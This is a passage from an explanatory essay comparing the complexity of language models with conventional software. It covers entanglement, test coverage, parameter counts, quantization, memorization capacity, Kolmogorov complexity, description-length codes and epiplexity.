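Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), drawing on systems they had to maintain. They call it entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts ice-cream sales from the temperature. If its developers add hours of sunshine as a second input and train it again, the weight on temperature will probably fall, because sunny days tend to be warm and the model can now base part of its prediction on sunshine. Removing an input, changing a training setting or changing how the developers select data has a similar effect.

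In ordinary software, good programmers keep the coupling between modules low. Sculley and colleagues think this is hard even for them in a learned system, because people use machine learning precisely where they can't specify the wanted behaviour without relying on data. They therefore can't specify exactly what each module should do either.

The dependencies are also harder to find. A compiler can list which pieces of code use which others, but few tools can do the same for data. In one of the paper's examples, a shop changes its product numbers and gives the model both the old and the new ones to ease the transition. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the seemingly unused code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions go wrong. Correcting an input that has always been slightly off can also make the model worse, because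 it has learned to compensate for the error.

The paper is about systems that predict things like clicks from dozens of separate signals, whereas a language model takes in text. But the model's developers choose sources of text and mix them in some proportion, so the same argument applies to the mix.

Sculley and colleagues also found ordinary software complexity around the model. They estimate that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine learning code, with the rest being "glue code" that moves data in and out. Developers often add to this complexity by writing each experiment as a branch in the main program and leaving it there. Each on-off switch doubles the number of combinations to test but adds only 1 to McCabe's cyclomatic complexity score. Ten switches therefore create 1,024 combinations but add only 10 to the score, so the paper isn't quite right to say that cyclomatic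 complexity increases exponentially. Leftover branches are still dangerous. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because nobody had removed old experimental code.

Henry and Kafura's information-flow formula gives some idea of how connected the parts of the network are. In the smallest GPT-2, a neuron in the second step of a layer takes 768 numbers as input and contributes to 768 others. If the neuron counts as a one-line procedure, its score is (768 × 768)², or about 348 billion, compared with 720 for the 20-line procedure in the earlier example. But the formula counts every connection equally, and many weights in a network are close to zero. So two groups of neurons might be almost independent even though every neuron in one connects to every neuron in the other.

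Daniel Filan and colleagues proposed a better measure in 2021 that takes the strength of the connections into account. They treated the network as a graph in which the strength of each edge is the absolute value of its weight. They then divided the neurons into groups and computed the normalized cut, which is a sum over the groups. Each group contributes the total strength of the edges that leave it, divided by the total strength of all the edges at its neurons, with edges inside the group counted twice because both ends are there. A low normalized cut means that the groups are nearly separate.

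In a small example, neurons A and B each feed neurons C and D. Edges A–C and B–D have strength 0.9, and edges A–D and B–C have strength 0.1. If A is grouped with C and B with D, the edges between the groups have a total strength of 0.2. The edge strengths at each group's neurons add up to 2.0, so each group contributes 0.2/2.0 = 0.1, and the normalized cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If all four edges had strength 0.5, the same grouping would have a normalized cut of 1.

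Filan and colleagues found that trained networks usually divide into groups more cleanly than they did before training, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled. This structural measure can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one, but it shows only that the neurons in a group are strongly connected. Finding out whether a group does an identifiable job, as a module in a program should, requires looking at what the neurons respond to.

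### Test coverage

Besides McCabe's number, testers use coverage, the share of a program that their tests have run. Code coverage is almost useless for a language model, because a single ordinary prompt runs most of the inference code. Even when tests take every branch both ways, they can miss combinations of branches. The unrolled two-neuron network needs only two tests to take every branch both ways. For example, x = 8, y = 4 turns both neurons on, and x = 2, y = 4 turns both off. Those tests miss two of the four regions, the ones where only one neuron is on.

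DeepXplore, a testing tool presented in 2017, replaces line coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The tool searches for inputs that raise this share and also make several similar networks disagree, which means at least one of them is wrong. It found many errors this way, including some in networks for self-driving cars.

Disagreement between the networks may explain most of the method's success. In the two-neuron example, with the threshold at zero, the single input x = 8, y = 4 gives 100 per cent neuron coverage, even though it tests only one region. Neuron coverage is weaker than branch coverage because it doesn't require any test in which a neuron is off. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes tests better, and concluded that it tends to make them worse. Inputs generated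 to raise coverage revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers.

Covering every region would be a stricter requirement, but there are too many regions to cover. The flat slice through three digits had around 40,000, four times the number of images in the standard test set for that task, and there are infinitely many other slices.

DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, requires more test coverage when a failure could have worse consequences. At the highest level, developers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "if a and b", this takes three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each false in turn. Each decision in the two-neuron network has only one condition, so the two tests above would satisfy even this rule, and one test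 would be enough if the network used GELU.

The European regulator, EASA, has therefore been developing a different kind of evidence for learned components, which it calls learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, EASA keeps established software methods for the code that runs the model. For the model itself, it asks developers to define the system's operating conditions and show that the training and test data represent them. A camera system that detects runways, for example, would need images from different airports, in fog and rain, and with the sun low.

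## Counting parameters and bits

People usually state the size of a language model as its number of parameters. This number measures the part of the model that training produces, and it doesn't depend on the inference code. When a developer publishes the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", anyone can check the count.

### Total and active parameters

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its documentation (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*), or more exactly 2.78 trillion according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion (Chen (2026), *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*). Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral announced in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion, rounded to one trillion in Gerke's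 *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*. The table also includes Mistral's previous model and two models from 2026, one from a South Korean government project (*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026)) and a much smaller one for Indian languages (*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026)).

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
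| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Indic-first model | 31.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 10.4% |

Active parameters are the ones the inference code uses for a given token. They are far fewer than the total because all five models use a mixture-of-experts design. In most layers, the step that transforms each vector separately has many alternative sets of parameters, called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token, and the code skips the others.

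The Indic-first model shows how the two counts come apart. It has 23 layers with experts. Each layer has 128 experts for the router to choose from, with 9,977,856 parameters each, and a shared expert twice that size that every token uses. The experts therefore hold

(128 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 ≈ 29.8 billion parameters

The router picks six experts in each layer, so a single token uses

(6 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 ≈ 1.8 billion

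The rest of the network brings the totals to 31.7 billion and 3.3 billion, though these depend on a counting convention. The 3.3 billion leaves out the table of starting vectors, from which the code reads only one row per token. Including the whole table gives 3.75 billion. The developers also added 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary. This change mostly lengthened tables, but it added 172 million parameters, more than the smallest GPT-2 has in total.

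The number of active parameters roughly measures how much arithmetic a token takes. It is a poor measure of what the file contains, because the next token may use different experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an earlier Mistral model that does about as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. Developers can also increase the total without adding arithmetic. The A.X K2 team raised the number of experts in a layer from 192 to 256 while keeping the active count at 33 billion. The total is the relevant count for Altman's "one set of numbers".

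### Guessing the size of closed models

Shrivastava points out in *Decoded* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the parameter counts of their leading models. One way to guess a model's size is to work out how large a model could produce tokens at the speed and price the company offers. The guess can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it depends on assumptions about the company's hardware, how many users share each chip and how much profit the company makes.

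Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate size from what a model knows. Nobody can work out the founding year of a minor university from general principles, so a model that gives the right year has probably stored it, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Li put together 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and asked them of open-weight models of known size. Scores rose by about the same amount for every tenfold increase in parameters, so he fitted a straight line:

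score = α × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + β

He then used the line in reverse to estimate a closed model's size from its score. In the first version of the paper, this gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

In their critique *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two serious problems. One was in the scoring. The first version of Li's test took off a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the harder levels. Li's code raised those negative scores to zero, although his paper said it didn't. That lifted the smallest models from about −0.39 to about 0.05, but the largest only from 0.51 to 0.57. Because the scores of models of known size then covered a narrower range, the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. An extra 0.1 in score multiplies the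 estimated number of parameters by 4.8 on Li's original line, but only by 2.3 without the adjustment.

The other problem was the questions, 131 of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong. One question was which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer was "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica have a Cape Simpson too. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They don't trust that number either, and offer it only as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices like these.

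Li has since revised the paper, removing the penalty for wrong answers and dropping 89 unclear questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion, which just about covers both earlier figures. Even this range may be too narrow, because only two of the open models he used to fit the line are above a trillion.

The method's estimates can also be far off for models whose size we know. It puts Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia at about 490 billion. This is partly because it scores a refusal the same as a lack of knowledge. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which he attributes to the later versions declining to answer more often.

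GPT-4, the model Altman was talking about, scored 68.6 per cent on Li's test. For models with almost the same score, the method gives an estimate of slightly over 600 billion parameters, with a range from about 190 billion to 2 trillion, which is too wide to determine even the first digit of GPT-4's parameter count.

As people repeat guesses like these, they tend to start treating them as facts. A January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article, whose opening appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*, describes a 200-billion-parameter model, "such as GPT4o", printed in 14-point type. The printout would cover 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco, and the largest models would cover Los Angeles. But OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, and the first version of Li's paper estimated it at 720 billion parameters, which would cover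 more than three times the area.

The picture gives a sense of scale. It works out to about a hundred numbers per sheet of letter paper. At 50 lines per sheet, the Linux kernel would cover about 12 acres. But as with the code metrics, random weights would give the same result as trained ones.

### Storing the same model in fewer bits

A parameter has no fixed size in bits. Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight, and Wallstreetcn calculates that Kimi K3 would take 5.56 terabytes at that precision. Moonshot released it with 4-bit weights, which would reduce its size to about 1.4 terabytes without changing the number of parameters.

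Storing weights at lower precision is called quantization. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. In a simple scheme, the 16 values for a group of weights might run from −0.16 to 0.14 in steps of 0.02. A weight of 0.013 then becomes 0.02, and a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04. The file stores a 4-bit code for each weight and the step size once for the whole group.

Such coarse rounding can damage a model, so Moonshot used quantization-aware training, in which the network learns with rounded weights so it can adapt to them. It did so only from the fine-tuning stage onwards, according to a passage from its technical report that a user quotes in *BF16 when?*, a discussion on the model's download page. Developers can also round a model after training. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 at 8 bits and also offers a 16-bit version. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, vLLM's guide to running the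 model, warns of a minor loss on image tasks with a 4-bit version, because the rounding was tuned mainly on text.

If a model works nearly as well with a quarter of its bits, the other three quarters can't have contributed much to what it does. But people can disagree about what counts as "nearly as well", and a loss that doesn't matter for summarizing emails might matter for medical questions.

Lossless compression avoids that argument because it restores every weight exactly. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Tianyi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a lossless method called DFloat11. The common 16-bit format, BF16, uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 bits for the exponent (the power of two that sets the scale) and 7 bits for the digits. Eight bits of exponent cover scales from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, but the weights of a trained network are nearly all small numbers of similar size, so a few exponents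 appear repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the exponent carried only about 2.6 bits of information on average, so they gave common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes. This cut average storage to about 11 bits per weight and made the file about 30 per cent smaller, with identical output.

The sign and digits of each weight look almost random, so lossless compression barely shrinks them. Yet quantization can discard most of the digits, so an exact copy of the weights contains a lot of detail that is hard to compress but hardly affects the model's answers.

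Pruning removes weights altogether. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh showed in *SparseGPT* (2023) that at least half the weights of very large models can be set to zero without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. Removing half the weights saves less than half the storage, because the file must also record which weights remain. If that record takes one bit per position, a table of 16-bit weights shrinks to an average of 9 bits per position, rather than to half its original size, which would be 8.

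A more drastic kind of pruning turns a mixture of experts into a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) reduces a model from 30.5 billion parameters to 3.3 billion this way. Each layer of the original model had 128 experts, and each new layer is as wide as eight of them side by side. Distillation then trains the small model to imitate the large one.

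The small model probably can't do everything the large one does, at least where obscure facts are concerned, so the cut of almost 90 per cent is weaker evidence of redundancy than it would otherwise be. Li found that the total number of parameters in a mixture of experts predicts its factual knowledge better than the number active for each token, accounting for 67 per cent of the variation in scores against 41 per cent. Benjamin and Lawrence think that comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and so differ little on that count. Judged by the typical error in predicting a model's size, the active count is only about 13 per cent worse. But they agree that a mixture of experts with 600 billion parameters in total knows about as much as a dense model of that size. Experts that are inactive for one token seem to hold facts used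 for others.

### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers can give a model a known amount of information and measure how much it retains, instead of shrinking the model until it stops working. Nobody knows how much information ordinary text contains, so two groups created their own data.

For *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li wrote short biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and other details at random. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16), and all the details of one person come to about 48 bits. The researchers trained models of different sizes on different numbers of biographies and used the models' predictions to calculate how many of those bits each model had learned.

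The models could store at most about 2 bits per parameter, so a biography took up about 24 parameters. To reach that limit, each fact had to appear around 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 didn't change the limit, but rounding them to 4 bits after training lowered it. Mixtures of experts stored somewhat less. Benjamin and Lawrence cite a figure of about 1.4 bits per parameter.

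John Morris and colleagues, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), used strings of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. The measure is

bits memorized = bits in the strings − the model's total surprise at them

With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each random token carries 11 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, encoding that token takes only 1 bit, so the model has memorized the other 10. In experiments, the total a model memorized rose as it trained on more random strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like GPT. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so nearly all the additional bits went unused.

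The two limits differ partly because they were measured on different tasks. To count as knowing a biography, a model has to connect a name with each of several facts, which is harder than continuing a string it has seen before. Neither limit measures how much information a model trained on ordinary text contains. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on real text and the dataset exceeded its capacity, the model memorized less of each document and got better at predicting new ones. Such general skills also use parameters, but researchers have no agreed way to count them in bits.

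There is some evidence that skills and facts take up space differently. According to the densing law, the ability a developer can get from a given number of parameters, as measured by tests of things like reasoning, doubles about every three and a half months. Li looked for the same trend in his factual questions, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After taking size into account, he found no clear improvement over time. Benjamin and Lawrence found the same in the data from his first version, whichever way they analysed it, but they object to his claim to have falsified the densing law, because it was never about recalling facts. If this is right, a model from 2026 may reason far better than one from 2023 with the same number of parameters, yet be no better at recalling obscure founding dates.

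### A trillion parameters and the Linux kernel

For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, these measures give very different totals:

| What is counted | Bits per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 16 | 2.1 TB |
| The same weights, losslessly compressed | about 11 | 1.4 TB |
| 4-bit weights | 4 | 0.53 TB |
| Capacity for random strings | 3.6 | 0.47 TB |
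| Capacity for facts | 2 | 0.26 TB |

The Linux kernel has 41.6 million lines. If an average line takes 40 bytes, including spaces and comments, its source text takes about 1.7 gigabytes. The 16-bit model is about 1,260 times as large, and at 3.6 bits per parameter it is still about 280 times as large. At 40 bytes per line, the two billion lines that made up almost everything in Google's shared repository in 2015 would take about 80 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model takes 0.47 terabytes, nearly six times as much.

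The 0.47 terabytes is an extrapolation and could be far off. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so the calculation applies their result to a model about 700 times larger. They also used dense models, while Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that mixture-of-experts models hold less per parameter. The 3.6 bits is what a parameter can hold when the training data is random and there is nothing to learn beyond memorizing it. Nobody has measured how much of that capacity a model of this size uses, or what it uses it for.

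For a consistent comparison, the kernel should also be compressed. Its source code is repetitive, and ordinary compression reduces it to roughly a tenth of its size. Comparing 0.47 terabytes with the compressed kernel raises the ratio from 280 to about 2,800. This still isn't quite fair, because 0.47 terabytes is an estimate of capacity, while the compressed kernel is a real file that anyone can unpack.

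Even with perfect compression, a byte of weights would not be equivalent to a byte of code, because a program is usually far more sensitive to small changes. But some bytes of source code, such as comments and variable names, are there only for human readers and do not affect what the program does. Weights contain nothing comparable, though they contain many digits that hardly matter.

The kernel also doesn't contain the documents, photographs and databases that people keep on Linux computers, whereas a model's file holds facts as well as procedures. A search engine and its web index would be a closer match for a language model than an operating system.

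## Measuring complexity by shortest description

Ordinary compression shrinks the Linux kernel's source code to about a tenth of its size, and a better compressor would shrink it further. The limit is the Kolmogorov complexity of the file, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the file x. Because K(x) is defined for any file, a neural network's weights and source code can be measured on the same scale, without deciding what counts as a line or a branch.

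The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest program for some file is in Python. To get a C version, you can write a Python interpreter in C and attach the Python program to it. The C version is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every file. If such interpreters take a megabyte, switching languages changes the complexity of a two-terabyte file of weights by at most one part in two million. For the eight-line function that counts exam passes, a megabyte would be far more than the length of the function itself, so the measure is only useful for large files.

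No program can compute K for every file. If one could, a short program could use it to search all possible files, from the shortest up, and print the first one with a K above a million bits. But this search program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so the file it printed would have a K below a million, which is a contradiction.

Compression still gives an upper limit, since the compressed file and the decompressor together are a program that prints the original. Lower limits are much harder to get. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which says that for any fixed system of axioms there is a number L, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that the system can't prove that any particular file has complexity above L, even though nearly all long files do. Kolmogorov complexity could therefore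 never confirm Altman's claim about GPT-4, though it can show that something is simpler than it looks.

### A bound from the training run

One way to show that a file of weights is simple is to reproduce it. Imagine a program that contains the training code, the training data in compressed form, and the random seed. A seed is a short number from which a pseudorandom generator computes the long stream of random-looking numbers that training needs, for the starting weights and the order of the data. The program unpacks the data, trains the network and prints the final weights. The shortest program that prints those weights can't be longer than this one, so

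K(weights) ≤ training code + compressed data + seed + c

The constant c covers the decompressor and the few lines that connect the parts. The bound is a case of the general rule K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which says that a computation f adds at most the length of its own shortest description, plus a constant, to the complexity of its input. Neither the number of parameters nor the training time appears in the bound.

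The bound holds only if the training run gives the same weights every time. A fixed seed makes the deliberate randomness repeatable. But when many chips work at once, they may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors. The program would have to force a fixed order or include a record of the differences.

For a language model, the data is by far the largest of the three parts. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens, and an excellent compressor compresses each token to 3 bits. The data then takes 3.75 terabytes, while the weights take 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. The bound is not useful here because storing the weights directly takes less space. The same is true of *microgpt*. Its 4,192 parameters take 17 kilobytes at 32 bits each, while the 32,033 names would take 64 kilobytes even at two bytes per name.

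The bound is more informative when a network was trained on little or no data. Before any training, the 16-bit weights of a network the size of Mistral Large 4 fill 2.1 terabytes and look like noise, but a short program and the random seed reproduce them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity is perhaps a few kilobytes.

Now suppose someone sets every bit of that file by tossing a coin. There are far fewer short programs than long files, so a short program can produce very few of the possible files. The chance that a program even 20 bits shorter than the file can produce it is less than one in a million. The complexity of these weights is therefore almost certainly the full 2.1 terabytes. If the generator was a good one, though, nobody could tell from the two files alone which one came from a seed.

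AlphaZero is a harder case for the measure. DeepMind presented it in 2018 as a single method for learning chess, shogi and Go. It started from the rules of the game, without human games, and improved by playing against itself. Because the program generates its own data, the data term in the bound disappears. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the trained networks are large and play better than any human. By Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero is hardly more complex than an untrained network, and far simpler than a network of the same size whose weights were set by coin tosses and which can't play. It is probably simpler than the Linux kernel too, since nobody knows a short program that would regenerate the kernel's source.

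These rankings are odd because Kolmogorov complexity counts noise as complexity and ignores computing time. Because it ignores computing time, thousands of hours of self-play add nothing to the measure.

### Two-part and prequential codes

Quantization shows that many digits of a model's weights hardly matter, but a program that prints the exact file has to get every digit right. A two-part code doesn't. Its purpose is to describe data, and it first states a model and then states the data with the model's help:

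total length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

L(data given the model) is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions, the same quantity that training reduces. A more detailed model takes more bits to describe but reduces the bits needed for the data. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that minimizes the sum of the two. Rounding the weights is therefore worthwhile if it saves more bits in describing the model than it adds in encoding the data.

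*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) reports an early measurement of this kind on deep networks. It uses 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 50,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The receiver already has the images, so the sender transmits only the labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Transmitting a network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32,000 kilobits for the parameters alone, about 200 times what all the photograph labels take without a model. The table shows the results for other codes.

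| Code | Digit labels (kilobits) | Photograph labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Pruned and quantized weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22 to 24 | 89 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational code states each weight only as precisely as the task needs, by giving a range of likely values instead of an exact number. The prequential code never states the weights at all. It works like this:

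1. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model, at 3.32 bits each.
2. The sender and the receiver each train the same network on those labels, with the same code and seed, so they end up with identical weights.
3. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block of labels. A label to which the network gave a probability of 99 per cent takes only about 0.015 bits.
4. Both sides retrain on all the labels so far and repeat the process.

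With this code, the digit labels took an average of 0.07 bits each, and the network used to encode them classified 99.5 per cent of new images correctly. The photograph labels took about 0.9 bits each. The best network for the photographs was encoding each new label in less than 3.32 bits after about 1,000 photographs, but it took 5,000 to offset the extra bits it had used on the early labels.

These codes can also show when a network has only memorized its data. Networks of this kind can learn to reproduce random labels, but no code can shorten those labels by more than a few bits, for the same reason that no program can shorten a file of coin tosses. When Blier and Ollivier gave a network random labels for the digits and trained it to minimize the variational code, its weights ended up containing no information.

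The 4.1 kilobits for the digits describe the labels and the network together. To separate them, Blier and Ollivier suggest subtracting the number of bits the labels would take if the receiver had the final network from the start. The difference is the information the weights contain about the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) represents it as the area between the loss curve and its final level.

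That area depends on how the network learned as well as what it learned. If two networks reach the same loss, the slower learner has the larger area and so appears to contain more information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) therefore defines the information a model absorbs relative to a particular learning algorithm, and distinguishes it from information in the sense of meaning.

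Conventional software has no loss curve, so a prequential code can't be used to measure its complexity. A two-part code works if the program makes predictions. For example, a programmer could write rules for recognizing digits by hand, compress the source code, and add the number of bits needed to encode the correct labels given the rules' predictions. This total would be directly comparable with a network's total on the same images. An operating system doesn't predict labels, so this method can't compare the Linux kernel with a language model.

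### What theorists have proved

A two-part code leaves open how to describe the model, and a poor choice can make a simple network look complicated. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that there are codes for transformers that avoid this in the long run. As the transformer gets more layers and a longer context, the shortest total comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code could achieve:

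min over f of [K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f)]

Here f is any computable way of predicting labels Y from inputs X, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In the proof, the transformer works as an interpreter, with most of its weights emulating a simple computer. Adding layers lets this computer run for more steps, and lengthening the context gives it more memory. Its program is stored in a series of vectors before the input. Describing the whole transformer then takes about as many bits as describing the program.

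The theorem covers transformers that label text, not ones that generate it. It holds only up to a constant, which may be large for any real model, and it concerns the best possible weights. Shaw and colleagues also built a version of the objective that can be used with ordinary training methods. On a small algorithmic task, this version favoured a simple solution they had built by hand, but standard training from random weights failed to find such a solution.

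Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates Kolmogorov complexity to the size of the weights. This matters because developers often use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. For networks that can apply the same layers over and over, the theorem is

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The left side is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each divided by δ (the smallest step between allowed values) and raised to the power p (which is at least 1), minimized over all networks that compute the function f. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every weight is either 0 or δ, the sum is the number of non-zero weights.

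The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. In a large table that is mostly zeros, the position of a non-zero weight carries information, and picking one position out of a million takes about 20 bits. A function whose shortest program has a million bits should therefore need about 50,000 non-zero weights. Musat proves the equivalence by showing how to turn any such network into a program that lists the positions, and how to store any program as a pattern of positions that a small circuit reads and runs.

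The two sides approach each other slowly. For a million bits, the formula gives 50,000 non-zero weights, but the pattern in the proof has about 375,000. Even for a trillion bits, the pattern has about twice as many as the formula gives. The theorem also requires fixed-precision weights and a memory that can grow without limit, and it does not cover which weights training finds. The paper is a preprint and discloses extensive use of language models in constructing the proofs, so the result needs independent checking.

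Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, work with ordinary ReLU networks. They define a small programming language with loops, conditions and arithmetic, and show how to convert each program into a network that gives the same answers for all inputs up to a chosen size. The network's description length is at most of the order of

L³ × V² × ln B

where L is the number of statements, V the number of variables and B the largest value a variable takes. One of their examples is a program of a few lines that checks whether a number is prime. A converted network can have a great many weights, but long stretches of them repeat, and the code states a repeated stretch once along with the number of repetitions.

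So a network can have a description not much longer than that of the program it imitates, however many parameters it has. This supports comparing networks with programs by description length. But all three results are about the shortest or smallest network that does a job, and a developer who has just trained a model cannot tell how far the model is from that minimum.

### Sophistication, effective complexity and depth

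Other measures are meant to leave out the noise. One is sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988. A file's sophistication is the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest set of files in which it is a typical member. The file is typical if nothing singles it out, so that the shortest way to identify it within the set is roughly to give its number in a list of the members. Those identifying bits are not counted. The coin-toss weights are typical of the set of all files of the same length, which takes one line to describe. The file of a billion ones can be a set by itself, which also takes one line to describe. Both files have almost no sophistication, although their Kolmogorov complexities are at opposite extremes.

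Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996, has the same aim. It is the length of a description of a thing's regularities, without its random details. Someone has to judge which features count as regularities, and this would be difficult when measuring a language model. For example, the founding date of a minor university could be counted as either a regularity or a detail.

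AlphaZero scores low on both measures. The program that trains its weights is a short description of the set containing only those weights, so their sophistication is tiny. Files with high sophistication are also hard to identify, because Chaitin's theorem rules out proving that any particular file has it.

Logical depth works better here because it measures how long the shortest program takes to run. The untrained weights and the coin-toss weights are shallow. AlphaZero's weights are deep, unless another short program can produce them in much less time than the thousands of hours of self-play on specialized chips used to train them.

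Nobody can compute depth exactly, since that would mean finding the shortest program. The number of arithmetic operations in training is a rough substitute. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens it is about

6 × N × D

Training a model with 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Finzi and colleagues estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 took about 10²⁵, roughly two million times as many.

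The number of training operations is a poor substitute for depth in some ways. A developer can double it by training wastefully, without making the result any deeper. A more basic problem for language models is that the training run is relevant to depth only if the program that carries it out is close to the shortest one that produces the weights. When the compressed training data is larger than the weights, a program that simply contains the weights and prints them is shorter, and it finishes almost at once. Depth may then be low even after months of training.

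The shortest known program that outputs the kernel's source is the compressed source with a decompressor, and it runs in seconds. That time doesn't include the nearly 11,000 person-years in scc's cost estimate, because human work is not part of a program's running time. Training operations can therefore be used to compare models, but hand-written code has no equivalent.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues tackle noise and free computing time together. Their measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), is the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Let T be the limit on computing time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, take the one with the smallest value of

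|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is again a two-part code. |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. The epiplexity, S, is the length of the program that minimizes the total. The time-bounded entropy, H, is the value of the other term for that program, and it measures the part of the data that looks random to this observer.

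Suppose the data is a million bits, about nine in ten of them ones, and there are only three programs to choose from.

| Program | Length (bits) | Surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats ones and zeros as equally likely | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Expects 90 per cent ones | 150 | 469,000 | 469,150 |
| Also computes a hidden pattern, slowly | 50,000 | 400,000 | 450,000 |

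For an observer with enough time to run the slow program, the data has an epiplexity of 50,000 bits. An observer without that time does best with the program that predicts 90 per cent ones, which gives the same data an epiplexity of 150 bits.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Weights generated from a hidden seed therefore count as noise with no structure, just as weights from coin tosses do, even though the seeded file has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity.

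The length of a program that plays chess well also depends on how much computing time it has. With practically unlimited computing power, a short program called minimax could search every possible continuation and play perfectly. A player with limited computing power has to learn about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, and a program that contains this knowledge is much longer. In this sense, AlphaZero's weights can hold information that the rules of chess do not hold for such a player.

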